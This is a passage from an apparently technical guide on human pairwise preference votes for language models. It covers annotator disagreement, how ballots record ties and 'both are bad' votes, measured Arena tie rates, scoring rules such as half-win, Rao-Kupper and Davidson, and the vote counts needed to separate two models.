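If disagreement came mainly from missed errors, it might fall as errors became rarer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why people disagreed in two datasets with several votes on every pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their favorite was slightly or significantly better, or that the two were tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as a preference. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, which is not a percentage and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

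Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. One dissenter among several raters can make a pair diverging, which helps explain why these shares are high. If four people are each right 84% of the time, so that any two of them agree 73% of the time, at least one will dissent on about half of all pairs of answers. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, and these shares are more informative.

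To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
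| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The mix of causes depends on the prompts, as the zeros for HelpSteer2 show, since MultiPref includes some prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The labels are uncertain because the three researchers agreed on the full set of causes with a kappa of just under 0.6. The samples are also so small that a share of 20% could easily be 10% or 33%.

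Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors play a part in only 14% and 24% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and should not be treated as noise. The share of errors is probably an underestimate, because a researcher can miss the same subtle mistake that the raters missed and may then attribute the disagreement to format.

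The categories help predict how agreement changes with stronger models. Better models should make fewer of the errors in the last row, which removes one source of disagreement. It also removes a source of agreement, because a blatant mistake can lead people with different tastes to vote the same way. Preferences about length and format apply to good answers as much as to poor ones. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and it depends on how differently the two models write. Two strong models with the same habits of length and layout could well produce fewer split votes than a strong and a mediocre model with different habits.

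Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models and measured the gap between the scores predicted for the two answers in each pair. For HelpSteer2, one model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. Diverging pairs had a smaller gap than clear wins, as expected if raters disagree more when answers are close, but ties had the smallest gap. When two answers are close, then, raters may call a tie more often than they prefer opposite answers.

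A small predicted gap did not help identify the most divisive pairs. The researchers compared randomly chosen strongly divisive pairs with randomly chosen other pairs and measured how often the divisive pair had the smaller gap. Chance would give 50%, and the ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%. But these models predicted individual raters' preferences correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and the other pairs included ties, which also have small gaps. Reward models that the researchers trained to predict the whole spread of opinion did better, at 58% to 65%.

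Automatic judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose between the MultiPref answers or call a tie, using the judging prompt from one of Arena's benchmarks. It picked a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs where they diverged. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. A developer who uses an automatic judge to decide which pairs need a second human vote will therefore miss many contested ones, which is another reason to choose pairs for a second vote at random.

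## Recording ties and interpreting the tie rate

When raters have little preference between two answers, they may guess, call a tie, reject both or skip the pair, depending on which options the voting interface offers. Two teams could show the same answers to the same people and accurately report tie rates of 0% and 35% because their interfaces offered different options.

### What each ballot shows and hides

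| Ballot | What the votes show | What they hide |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: A or B | A winner for every pair | Whether the rater saw any difference |
| A, B or tie | Also how often neither answer was better | Whether tied answers were good or bad |
| A, B, "both good" or "both bad" | Also whether tied answers were acceptable | Which of two bad answers was less bad |
| A, B, "tie" or "both are bad" | Also how often both answers failed | The same, and whether tied answers were good or merely passable |
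| Five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better" | Also how strong the preference was | Whether the answers were good or bad |

When raters must pick a winner, some votes are guesses, which pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose raters see no difference on 30% of pairs and favor model A on 60% of the rest. A's forced-choice win rate would be 57%, the same as if raters saw a difference on every pair and favored A on 57% of them. A tie option distinguishes these cases, and counting each tie as half a win still gives 57%.

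The tie option is only useful if analysts keep the ties. Compar:IA, the French government's model comparison site, lets visitors vote for one of two anonymous models or declare a tie. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of how length and formatting affect those votes, kept 137,293 decisive votes in French and dropped the ties. That suited its question, but readers can't calculate the tie rate from the remaining votes.

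According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's Showdown leaderboard choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". Scale AI scores the last two identically, as half a win for each model, so the distinction has no effect on the ranking. Recording it is still useful, because a team that gets 30% "both good" probably needs harder prompts, while one that gets 30% "both bad" needs better models.

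A rater can dislike both answers and still prefer one of them, but a "both bad" vote doesn't record that preference. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change. As "both are bad" votes on those pairs became more common, they replaced decisive votes, while ties held steady. The ranking therefore lost preferences that voters might once have recorded. A private comparison can avoid this by asking raters separately which answer is better and whether that answer is good enough to use.

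In the October 2026 study of people's own ChatGPT histories, which used a five-point scale, 18% of votes were "about the same". This isn't strictly comparable with the tie rate on a three-option ballot, because some raters who chose "slightly better" might have called a tie if their only options had been A, B or a tie.

How the chat continues after a vote can also influence the vote. On Showdown, the chat continues from the winning answer or, after a tie, from the answer of the model the user was already talking to. Someone who slightly prefers the new model's answer therefore has a reason to vote for it instead of a tie. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a similar arrangement on Arena's 2025 interface. After a decisive vote, both of the next two models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the earlier answer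 from its own side of the screen, so the two models being compared have different histories. About 30% of the votes in that release came after the first vote in a conversation.

Some of Arena's counted votes are now effectively forced choices. When the site turns a direct chat with one model into a comparison, the visitor can vote for an answer or skip, and Arena discards the skips. A visitor who skips may have read both answers and seen no difference, which in an ordinary battle would have been a tie. If 35% of ordinary votes pick no winner and direct chats supply a fifth of all counted votes, the combined rate is 28%, without any change in visitors' opinions. Direct chats also bring longer and harder questions and more coding than ordinary battles.

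Arena also planned to add the direct-chat votes it had collected since March 2026. Its tie rate from that month onwards is therefore comparable with earlier figures only if the analyst excludes those votes.

### Measured tie rates

Published tie rates for Arena differ widely. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models were ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give a range of roughly 30% to 40% for three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web, and 30,000 on models that answer questions about images. If read as a trend, these figures would mean that ties had risen by half or more in about a year.

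The more likely explanation is that Ameli and colleagues' total leaves out "both are bad" votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, which also covers 129 models. Pairs of unrelated models tied in 35% of votes. That figure must include "both are bad" votes, because voters picked a winner in at least 1.14 million cases, or 63%, which leaves at most 37% for everything else.

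Chen and colleagues used the same log. They found that "both are bad" made up 17% of votes on unchanged models and about 20% of votes across the platform at the start and end of their study period. Subtracting these shares from the combined 35% leaves plain ties at 15% to 18% of all votes. That is 19% to 22% of the votes that remain once "both are bad" is excluded, a range that includes the 20.4%. The totals also fit, since removing a fifth of 1.8 million votes leaves 1.44 million, not far above the 1.37 million that Ameli and colleagues counted.

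This reconstruction uses rounded totals, so some details could be wrong. Differences in models and prompts may also explain part of the gap, particularly for the search and image votes. But the calculation shows that the same set of votes can have a tie rate of 35%, about 20% or about 16%, depending on how the analyst treats "both are bad" votes.

Outside Arena, people who have a single tie option use it on a similar share of pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 13,952 human comparisons between written arguments, in which people called a tie on 14.4% of pairs when judging logic, 15.6% when judging dialectic and 17.6% when judging rhetoric. The tie rate therefore depends on the question raters are asked, even when the texts stay the same.

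| Source | Comparisons | Which votes count as ties | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameli and colleagues | 1.37 million on Arena | Probably plain ties, with "both are bad" removed from the total | 20.4% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 1.8 million on Arena | Ties and "both are bad" | 35% for unrelated models |
| Tang and colleagues | 160,000 in three Arena sets | Probably ties and "both are bad" | 30% to 40% |
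| Chen and colleagues | 1.26 million on Arena, unchanged models | "Both are bad" only | 17.1% |
| *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* | 13,952 pairs of arguments | One tie option | 14.4% to 17.6% |
| ChatGPT histories study, 2026 | Answers to users' own questions | "About the same" | 18% |

Language models used as judges don't reliably predict how often people will call a tie. On the same pairs of arguments, Mistral-7B, a small open model, called a tie up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. Larger models called fewer ties, and GPT-4 called too few in Cohere's test of Aya.

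### Whether close or strong models tie more often

The claim that stronger pairs tie more combines two ideas. One is that ties become more common as the gap between two models narrows. The other is that two excellent models tie more often than two mediocre ones separated by the same gap. The second is known to hold in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, notes that draws are demonstrably more likely between strong players than between weak ones, and he built a rating system that allows for this.

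Tang and colleagues tested the first idea on all 106,000 text votes. They grouped the votes by the gap between the two models' ratings and compared the groups' draw rates. The draw rate was almost the same at every gap except the widest tenth, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96 times the usual rate. They conclude that closeness in rating has no substantial connection to draws.

The statistician Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties, a standard one, also predicts a roughly flat line. Ties become less likely as the gap grows, but slowly. If two equal models tie in 35% of votes, models 100 points apart should tie in 34%, models 200 points apart in just under 32%, and models 400 points apart in 24%. The small drop that Tang and colleagues found at the widest gaps is about what Davidson's model gives for a 200-point gap. Their result is therefore good evidence that you can learn very little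 about the gap from a tie rate, since nobody running an ordinary comparison could distinguish 34% from 35%. It is only weak evidence that closeness has no effect.

Similarity in how two models write seems to affect the tie rate more. Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models by family, using public names and descriptions. Different versions of one model, such as GPT-4 from March and from June 2023, tied in 44% of votes. Different sizes within one generation, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, tied in 43%, and unrelated models tied in 35%. Related models tend to have similar scores, which could have explained the difference, so Bakshi and colleagues repeated the comparison within bands of similar score gaps. Different sizes tied more than unrelated models in every band, and different versions did so in three of the four bands that contained such pairs. Pairs whose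 answers used more similar wording also tied more, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43.

When voters picked a winner between two related models, they agreed more often than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A developer who compares a new version of a model with the old one should therefore expect many ties and a fairly clear result among the remaining votes.

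Ameli and colleagues also found that ties depend on more than the score gap. Standard statistical models with a single setting for the overall frequency of ties missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%. Letting that setting vary between pairs of language models cut the error about a hundredfold. A more flexible model nearly always fits better, so the simple models' error is more informative than the size of the improvement.

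### Easy prompts and prompts with one right answer

Tang and colleagues proposed that draws reflect the prompt more than the models. Both models will get a very easy question right, and two good replies to a question with one correct answer will look much the same. To test this, they sampled 3,000 of the text votes and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity.

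Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity, meaning highly objective ones. If 35% of other votes end in a draw, about 48% of votes on very easy prompts would. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. At all other ratings, the draw rate was not significantly different from normal.

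The researchers also checked whether draws help to predict later votes. They went through the votes in date order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Predictions improved slightly when they skipped the update after a draw. With the Bradley-Terry method on the web-search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help. Arena fits all its votes at once instead of updating after each one, so these gains may not carry over to its leaderboard.

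The results on difficulty are limited because GPT-4.1 was the only judge of difficulty and, with 3,000 votes spread over six ratings, some ratings have few votes. The effects of difficulty and objectivity also can't simply be added together, because they overlap. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is both very easy and highly objective.

Tang and colleagues count plain ties and "both are bad" votes together as draws. They attribute draws to both models succeeding, which fits a plain tie but not a "both are bad" vote. If voters choose plain ties more often on easy prompts and "both are bad" more often on hard ones, the combined draw rate could stay flat across the middle of the difficulty scale while the rates of both kinds of vote change. Repeating the analysis with plain ties alone would show whether this happened.

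If the finding holds, the tie rate could rise as models improve and more prompts become easy for both. At the rates above, though, increasing very easy prompts from 10% to 30% of the total would raise the overall tie rate by less than 3 percentage points.

People may also ask harder questions as models improve. LMArena classed 37% of new prompts on its 2025 interface as hard, substantially more than in earlier data. Part of the increase may come from a new classifier, which caught 60% of hard prompts in a test, compared with 49% for the old one.

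### Whether ties have risen over time

None of these analyses shows ties becoming more common as models improve. When LMArena released 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, it published trends in prompt types, languages, scores and the effect of style, but not in ties. Bakshi and colleagues used that release and one of 106,000 votes from June to August 2024, but they compared kinds of pairs rather than months. Chen and colleagues looked at ties by date, but only for models that stayed the same.

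One analysis used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each vote could not have changed, because they were either dated versions from a company or models with fixed, published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. This share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% overall in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The share of ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

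Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to please as better models appeared. The same voters grew harsher by 1.9 points a month, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than those who first voted in 2023. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. They could not see the text of the prompts. They adjusted for language, difficulty labels and other recorded features, but prompts may have become harder in ways the recorded features don't capture.

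Anyone tracking a tie rate should count "both are bad" votes separately from ties. An analyst who combined them would see the rate on those 14 pairs rise by nearly 8 points in a year and might conclude that models were becoming harder to tell apart, even though people called the answers equal no more often than before.

Across all of Arena, including new models, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Voters' standards seem to have risen enough to offset the better answers.

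The finding on plain ties doesn't show whether two strong models tie more than two weak ones, because each pair in the study had a fixed strength. The 1.8-million-vote log has the data for a direct test, including both models' names, the vote and the date. An analyst could take pairs with similar score gaps in the same month and check whether plain ties are more common when both scores are high than when both are low. Comparing within a single month matters because voters' standards shift.

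### Raters who rarely or often call ties

Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In the comparison of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, the 15 experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. The lower agreement could also arise because an expert who calls many ties casts fewer decisive votes, which makes that expert's ranking noisier. Some of the variation in tie rates may come from the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different type.

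If raters of model answers varied as much, the choice of raters could easily change the measured tie rate. For example, if individual tie rates were spread evenly between 0% and 25.7%, two randomly chosen panels of five judging the same pairs could quite easily differ by 5 percentage points in their average tie rate. A team that compares the tie rates of two model pairs should therefore use the same raters for both and report how often each rater called a tie.

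Researchers who test food and household products have studied the same problem for decades. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) describes a preference bias, in which consumers tend to name a favorite even when they can answer "no preference", so tests overestimate how many people have one. Researchers measure this bias with placebo pairs, which are two samples of the same product. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) did this with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. Placebo pairs can also identify people who avoid the "no preference" option, so that researchers can remove their answers (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011, *Paired Preference Tests*).

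The share of people who state a preference between two identical products varies with the type of product, so a figure measured with cookies can't be used for orange juice. The share probably also differs between prompts about code and prompts for poems. Some statisticians call the expected share an identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no preference option* shows that one statistical test based on such a norm gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

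A placebo pair is harder to make for text than for cookies, because readers can see when two answers match word for word. Identical answers are still useful for catching careless raters, but a better baseline for the tie rate is a pair of different answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. Neither side has an overall advantage in these pairs, so their tie rate shows how often raters call a tie when two models are equally strong.

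Measuring the baseline takes many votes. With 100 such pairs, a tie rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to distinguish it from the 35% that Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated models. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points.

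## Turning votes and ties into model scores

The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so if voters can choose a tie, the analyst needs a rule for handling those votes. Suppose models A and B meet in 100 comparisons, of which A wins 40, B wins 30 and 30 are ties. Depending on the rule, A leads by 35, 38 or 50 Elo points.

### Half a win each, or no vote at all

The most common rule gives each model half a win for every tie. If A has W_A wins, B has W_B wins and there are T ties, then

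A's share = (W_A + T/2) / (W_A + W_B + T)

gap in points = 400 × log10(A's share / B's share)

A's share in the example is (40 + 15)/100, or 55%, which gives a gap of 35 points. LMSYS used this rule when it moved Arena to the Bradley-Terry model in 2023. LMArena later published its ranking code as Arena-Rank. The code contains the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features such as style, and its announcement mentions no separate model of ties.

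Analysts count a tie as half a win for each model in several ways. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds 0.5 to each model's win count for every tie. Scale AI records a tie as an outcome of 0.5 and fits its statistical model to that value. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks systems that answer questions from the scientific literature, duplicates every vote, then counts half of the tied records as wins for one model and half as wins for the other, so a decisive vote becomes two wins for the same model.

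The three methods produce the same scores, but copying the votes can make the confidence intervals too narrow. If the software treats the copies as new votes, the interval for two closely matched models is about 29% too narrow when there are no ties and about 15% too narrow when 30% of votes are ties. Resampling the original votes before copying them avoids the error.

The simplest alternative is to drop the ties. A then has 40 of 70 decisive votes, or 57.1%, and leads by 50 points. The 55% estimates A's share of all votes, with ties split evenly, while the 57.1% covers only votes in which the rater had a preference.

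### How a higher tie rate narrows the gap

If half of the 100 votes are ties and the decisive votes still split four to three, A wins 28.6% of all votes and B wins 21.4%. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a share of 53.6% and a lead of 25 points, down from 35. If the analyst drops the ties, the lead is still 50 points.

For models that are fairly close, the half-win gap is roughly the decisive-vote gap multiplied by one minus the tie rate. A decisive-vote gap of 50 becomes a half-win gap of about 35 when 30% of votes are ties, and about 25 when half are. Two leaderboards with different tie rates can therefore show different gaps for the same pair even if their voters' decisive preferences are identical. Scores on one leaderboard can also move closer together over time just because voters call more ties.

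"Both are bad" votes have the same effect if the analyst counts them as ties. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". If one model won 57.1% of the decisive votes at those rates, its lead would be

- 32 points with both kinds of vote counted as half-wins
- 39 points with ties counted as half-wins and "both are bad" votes dropped
- 50 points with both dropped.

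Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% on 14 unchanged pairs of models. If ties stayed at 18.7%, that rise alone would have cut a 33-point lead under the first rule to 29 points.

Counting ties as half-wins also shrinks large leads proportionally more than small ones if the tie rate is the same at every gap. Tang and colleagues found nearly the same draw rate whether two models were close or far apart. If 35% of votes are ties at every gap, a 100-point lead among decisive votes becomes 64 points, and a 400-point lead becomes 206. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a model 400 points ahead should take 91% of the votes, counting ties as half, but a fixed 35% tie rate caps any model's share at 82.5%.

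With only two models, counting a tie as half a win and dropping ties always put the same model ahead, the one with more wins. With three or more models, the choice of rule can change the order. Suppose models X and Y have each been compared 100 times with the same opponent. X won 50, lost 20 and tied 30. Y won 66, lost 34 and tied none. If ties count as half a win, Y leads with 66% to X's 65%. If the analyst drops ties, X leads with 71% to Y's 66%. Real models are unlikely to differ so much in how often they tie, but Bakshi and colleagues found more ties between related models, so a model often compared with related models ties more often than one that isn't.

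### Rao-Kupper and Davidson: ties as a third outcome

Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) developed the two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that predict ties as well as wins and losses. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives both sets of formulas, shown below, in which each model has a positive strength π. A strength converts to points as 400 × log10(π), so a model with twice another's strength is about 120 points ahead.

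Rao and Kupper's model adds one number, κ, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (κπ_A + π_B)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

κ can be interpreted as a threshold. The rater judges how much better one answer is and votes for it only if the difference is large enough to notice. When κ is 1, there is no threshold and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In the example with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, κ is 1.87 and A leads by 38 points. The threshold is 109 points on the same scale, so a rater typically needs to see a difference almost three times A's average lead before picking a winner.

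Davidson's model puts the extra number, ν, in a term that both models share:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

The win probabilities for A and B have the same denominator, so the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is π_A/π_B, whatever the tie rate. In the example this ratio is 40/30, which gives A a lead of 50 points, the same as when ties are dropped. The fitted ν is 0.87, so two equally strong models would tie on 30% of votes.

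| Rule | Lead with 30% ties | Lead with 50% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 35 points | 25 points |
| Ties dropped | 50 points | 50 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 38 points | 33 points |
| Davidson | 50 points | 50 points |

Each row scores the same votes under a different rule, so scores from different rows aren't comparable. The conversion from points to win rates also depends on the rule. A 50-point Davidson lead means that A wins 57% of the decisive votes, but A's share of all votes also depends on the tie parameter ν.

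If raters become more reluctant to pick a winner, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the stronger language model will win a larger share of the decisive votes, because only the larger differences still produce one. For the language models in the example, raising Rao and Kupper's threshold until half the votes are ties would lift A's share of decisive votes from 57.1% to 58.2%. Davidson's model predicts no change in that share, because it treats whether a vote is a tie separately from who wins if it isn't.

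Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of votes, so for a private comparison the choice between the two models is mostly a matter of convenience. Davidson's model is easier to explain because a reader can check its gap against the decisive votes by hand.

A two-step structure also makes it easy to correct for other habits of the judge. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had a language model compare pairs of cover letters and name the features on which they differed, such as work experience. Their statistical model first predicts whether the judge will mention a feature, then which letter it will favor on that feature. The model corrects for the order of the letters only in the second step. With human voters, the same design would keep a preference for the left-hand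 answer from affecting the estimated tie rate.

Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping ties only when there are two models, or when every pair has its own ν. With many models and a single ν, a pair's tie rate affects its gap. If the other pairs have fixed ν at 0.87 and one pair has 50% ties with decisive votes split four to three, fitting that pair's votes gives a lead of about 36 points, compared with 50 when ties are dropped. The lead shrinks because the fit treats the extra ties as evidence that the two models are close. That inference may be wrong, because the high tie rates in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* came from models of the same family, including some pairs whose decisive votes clearly favored one side.

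Researchers unsure which rule to use can fit more than one. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) presents two rankings from the same records of wins and ties, one from a Bradley-Terry model with each tie split equally and the other from Davidson's model. A lead that appears under only one rule is not robust enough to announce.

### Different tie rates for different models and prompts

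A single tie setting assumes that all pairs of models are equally prone to ties after accounting for their strengths. Ameli and colleagues tested this assumption on their 1.37 million Arena comparisons. They fitted 30 variants of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. The variants differed in how much detail they used to model ties and in whether they allowed the performances of different language models to be correlated.

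The best fits came from what the researchers call a factored tie model. Their data covered 129 language models, or 8,256 possible pairs, with an average of only about 166 votes per pair and far fewer for many pairs. A separate tie setting for each pair would therefore have rested on very little evidence. The factored model instead gives each language model a few numbers and calculates a pair's tie setting from the numbers of its two members. With ten numbers per language model, for example, 1,290 numbers would cover all the pairs. The factored model can still represent a language model that ties often with all the others because it gives short, standard answers, or two language models that tie especially often with each other because they have similar habits.

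Predicting ties better doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking, because the ranking depends mainly on wins and losses. The same votes that reveal a pair's tie rate give little evidence about which of two close models is better. The factored model is most useful to someone running a leaderboard of dozens of models who needs to know how many votes will produce no winner. A team comparing two models has only one pair, and a single ν or κ already reproduces that pair's tie rate exactly.

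*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a system that predicts a separate leaderboard for each prompt, and one version uses a Rao-Kupper model whose tie setting also changes with the prompt. This fits the finding of Tang and colleagues that very easy prompts and highly objective ones produce more ties. Under a half-win rule, a tie on "What is the capital of France?" counts as evidence that the two language models are close, while a scoring method with a prompt-dependent tie setting can attribute much of that tie to the question.

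*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also treats "both are bad" votes as a separate outcome. Its "grounded" Rao-Kupper model adds an imaginary bad model whose score is fixed at zero. A "both are bad" vote becomes more likely when both real models have low scores. Unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, a grounded score is meaningful by itself because it indicates how far a model is from being unacceptable.

That advantage depends on voters keeping the same standard for a bad answer, and the rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged models suggests that they do not. Comparing grounded scores from 2023 and 2024 would make those models seem to have become worse, when voters may just have become harder to please. It is therefore safest to compare grounded scores only within one collection period.

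### Whether draws help to predict later votes

In a test by Tang and colleagues, predictions of future votes improved slightly when rating systems skipped the update after each draw. If a draw is good evidence that two models are close, using it should improve those predictions. The test covered four systems that update their scores after each vote: Elo, a version of Bradley-Terry that works the same way, Glicko-2 (a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed to match players on Xbox Live.

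In Elo, a draw counts as a score of 0.5 and moves the two ratings towards each other. If model A is 100 points ahead, its expected score is 0.64. With a typical step size of 32, a draw therefore lowers A's rating by 32 × (0.64 − 0.5), or about 4.5 points, and raises its opponent's by the same amount. When the rating systems skipped these updates, they still had to predict draws.

Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry produce only a win probability, so the researchers added a draw margin and predicted a draw whenever the two models' win probabilities were close enough. They tuned the margin on the first 5% of each set of votes while updating ratings on draws, then used the same margin for the run that ignored draws. This slightly favored the standard method, which updates on draws.

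| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draw updates |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are relative, so the absolute gains are smaller. Elo's accuracy on the image votes rose from 42.8% to 45.1%, the largest improvement in any overall score, and most of the other gains were below one percentage point. Accuracy was low throughout because there were three possible outcomes and 30% to 40% of votes were draws, so always predicting a draw would have been right that often.

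The improvement is small but fairly consistent. It was statistically significant in 18 of 23 comparisons, and it also appeared in predictions of wins and losses alone, where the median gain was 0.7%. Varying the draw margin did not change the conclusion, because ignoring draws gave better predictions of draws at any given level of accuracy on wins and losses.

The test measures how often a system predicts the right outcome, but not how well it estimates the odds. A team needs good estimates of the odds to know whether 52% or 60% of its users will prefer the new version. The test also covers only systems that update after each vote, in which a tie on an easy prompt can distort a rating until later votes correct it. Repeating the test with a model fitted to all earlier votes, with and without ties, would show whether Arena should change its rule.

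### Which rule to use, and what to report

Half-win scoring is the best default for a headline score. It uses every vote, gives the same scale as Arena, and keeps a tiny preference from looking like a large one. If a new version of a model wins 40 of 1,000 votes, the old one wins 20, and 940 are ties, dropping the ties gives the new version a two-to-one record and a 120-point lead. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a score of 51% and a 7-point lead, which better describes what most users would notice after a switch.

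Dropping ties is better for measuring which model people prefer when they see a difference, or for comparing two studies that have different tie options. The resulting score depends less on the ballot, though still partly, because forced-choice votes include guesses. Davidson's model is a good choice for ranking several models when the analyst also wants to predict ties. The factored version is worth its extra complexity only with many models and many votes.

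Whichever scoring rule a report uses, it should publish the raw counts for each pair of models: wins for A, wins for B, ties and, if the ballot had that option, "both are bad" votes. Readers can then apply the rule they prefer. The report should also name its scoring rule and say whether it counted "both are bad" votes as ties. For the example above, one sentence is enough: "A won 40 of 100 votes, B won 30 and 30 were ties, on a ballot with no 'both are bad' option; counting ties as half-wins, A scored 55% (a 35-point Elo lead), and it won 57% of the decisive votes."

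## Calculating how many votes are needed to separate two models

Detecting a 50-point gap between two models takes about 380 decisive votes, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 9,500. These figures depend on how much a vote share varies by chance. If model A would win a share p of decisive votes in the long run, its share in a sample of n decisive votes typically differs from p by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. Under the usual test, the difference between the models is significant at the 5% level when A's observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

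Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. A sample result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its long-run value 20% of the time, so p has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors above 50%. Setting p − 0.5 equal to 2.80 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same formula for 90% power, which takes about a third more votes.

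| Gap in points | Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes, 80% power | Decisive votes, 90% power | All votes at a 30% tie rate, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 130 | 140 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 | 550 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 | 13,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 51,000 | 54,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. By the same formula, a test with n decisive votes has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 973/√n points. With 500 decisive votes, that gap is about 44 points, and the test will usually miss a 20-point gap.

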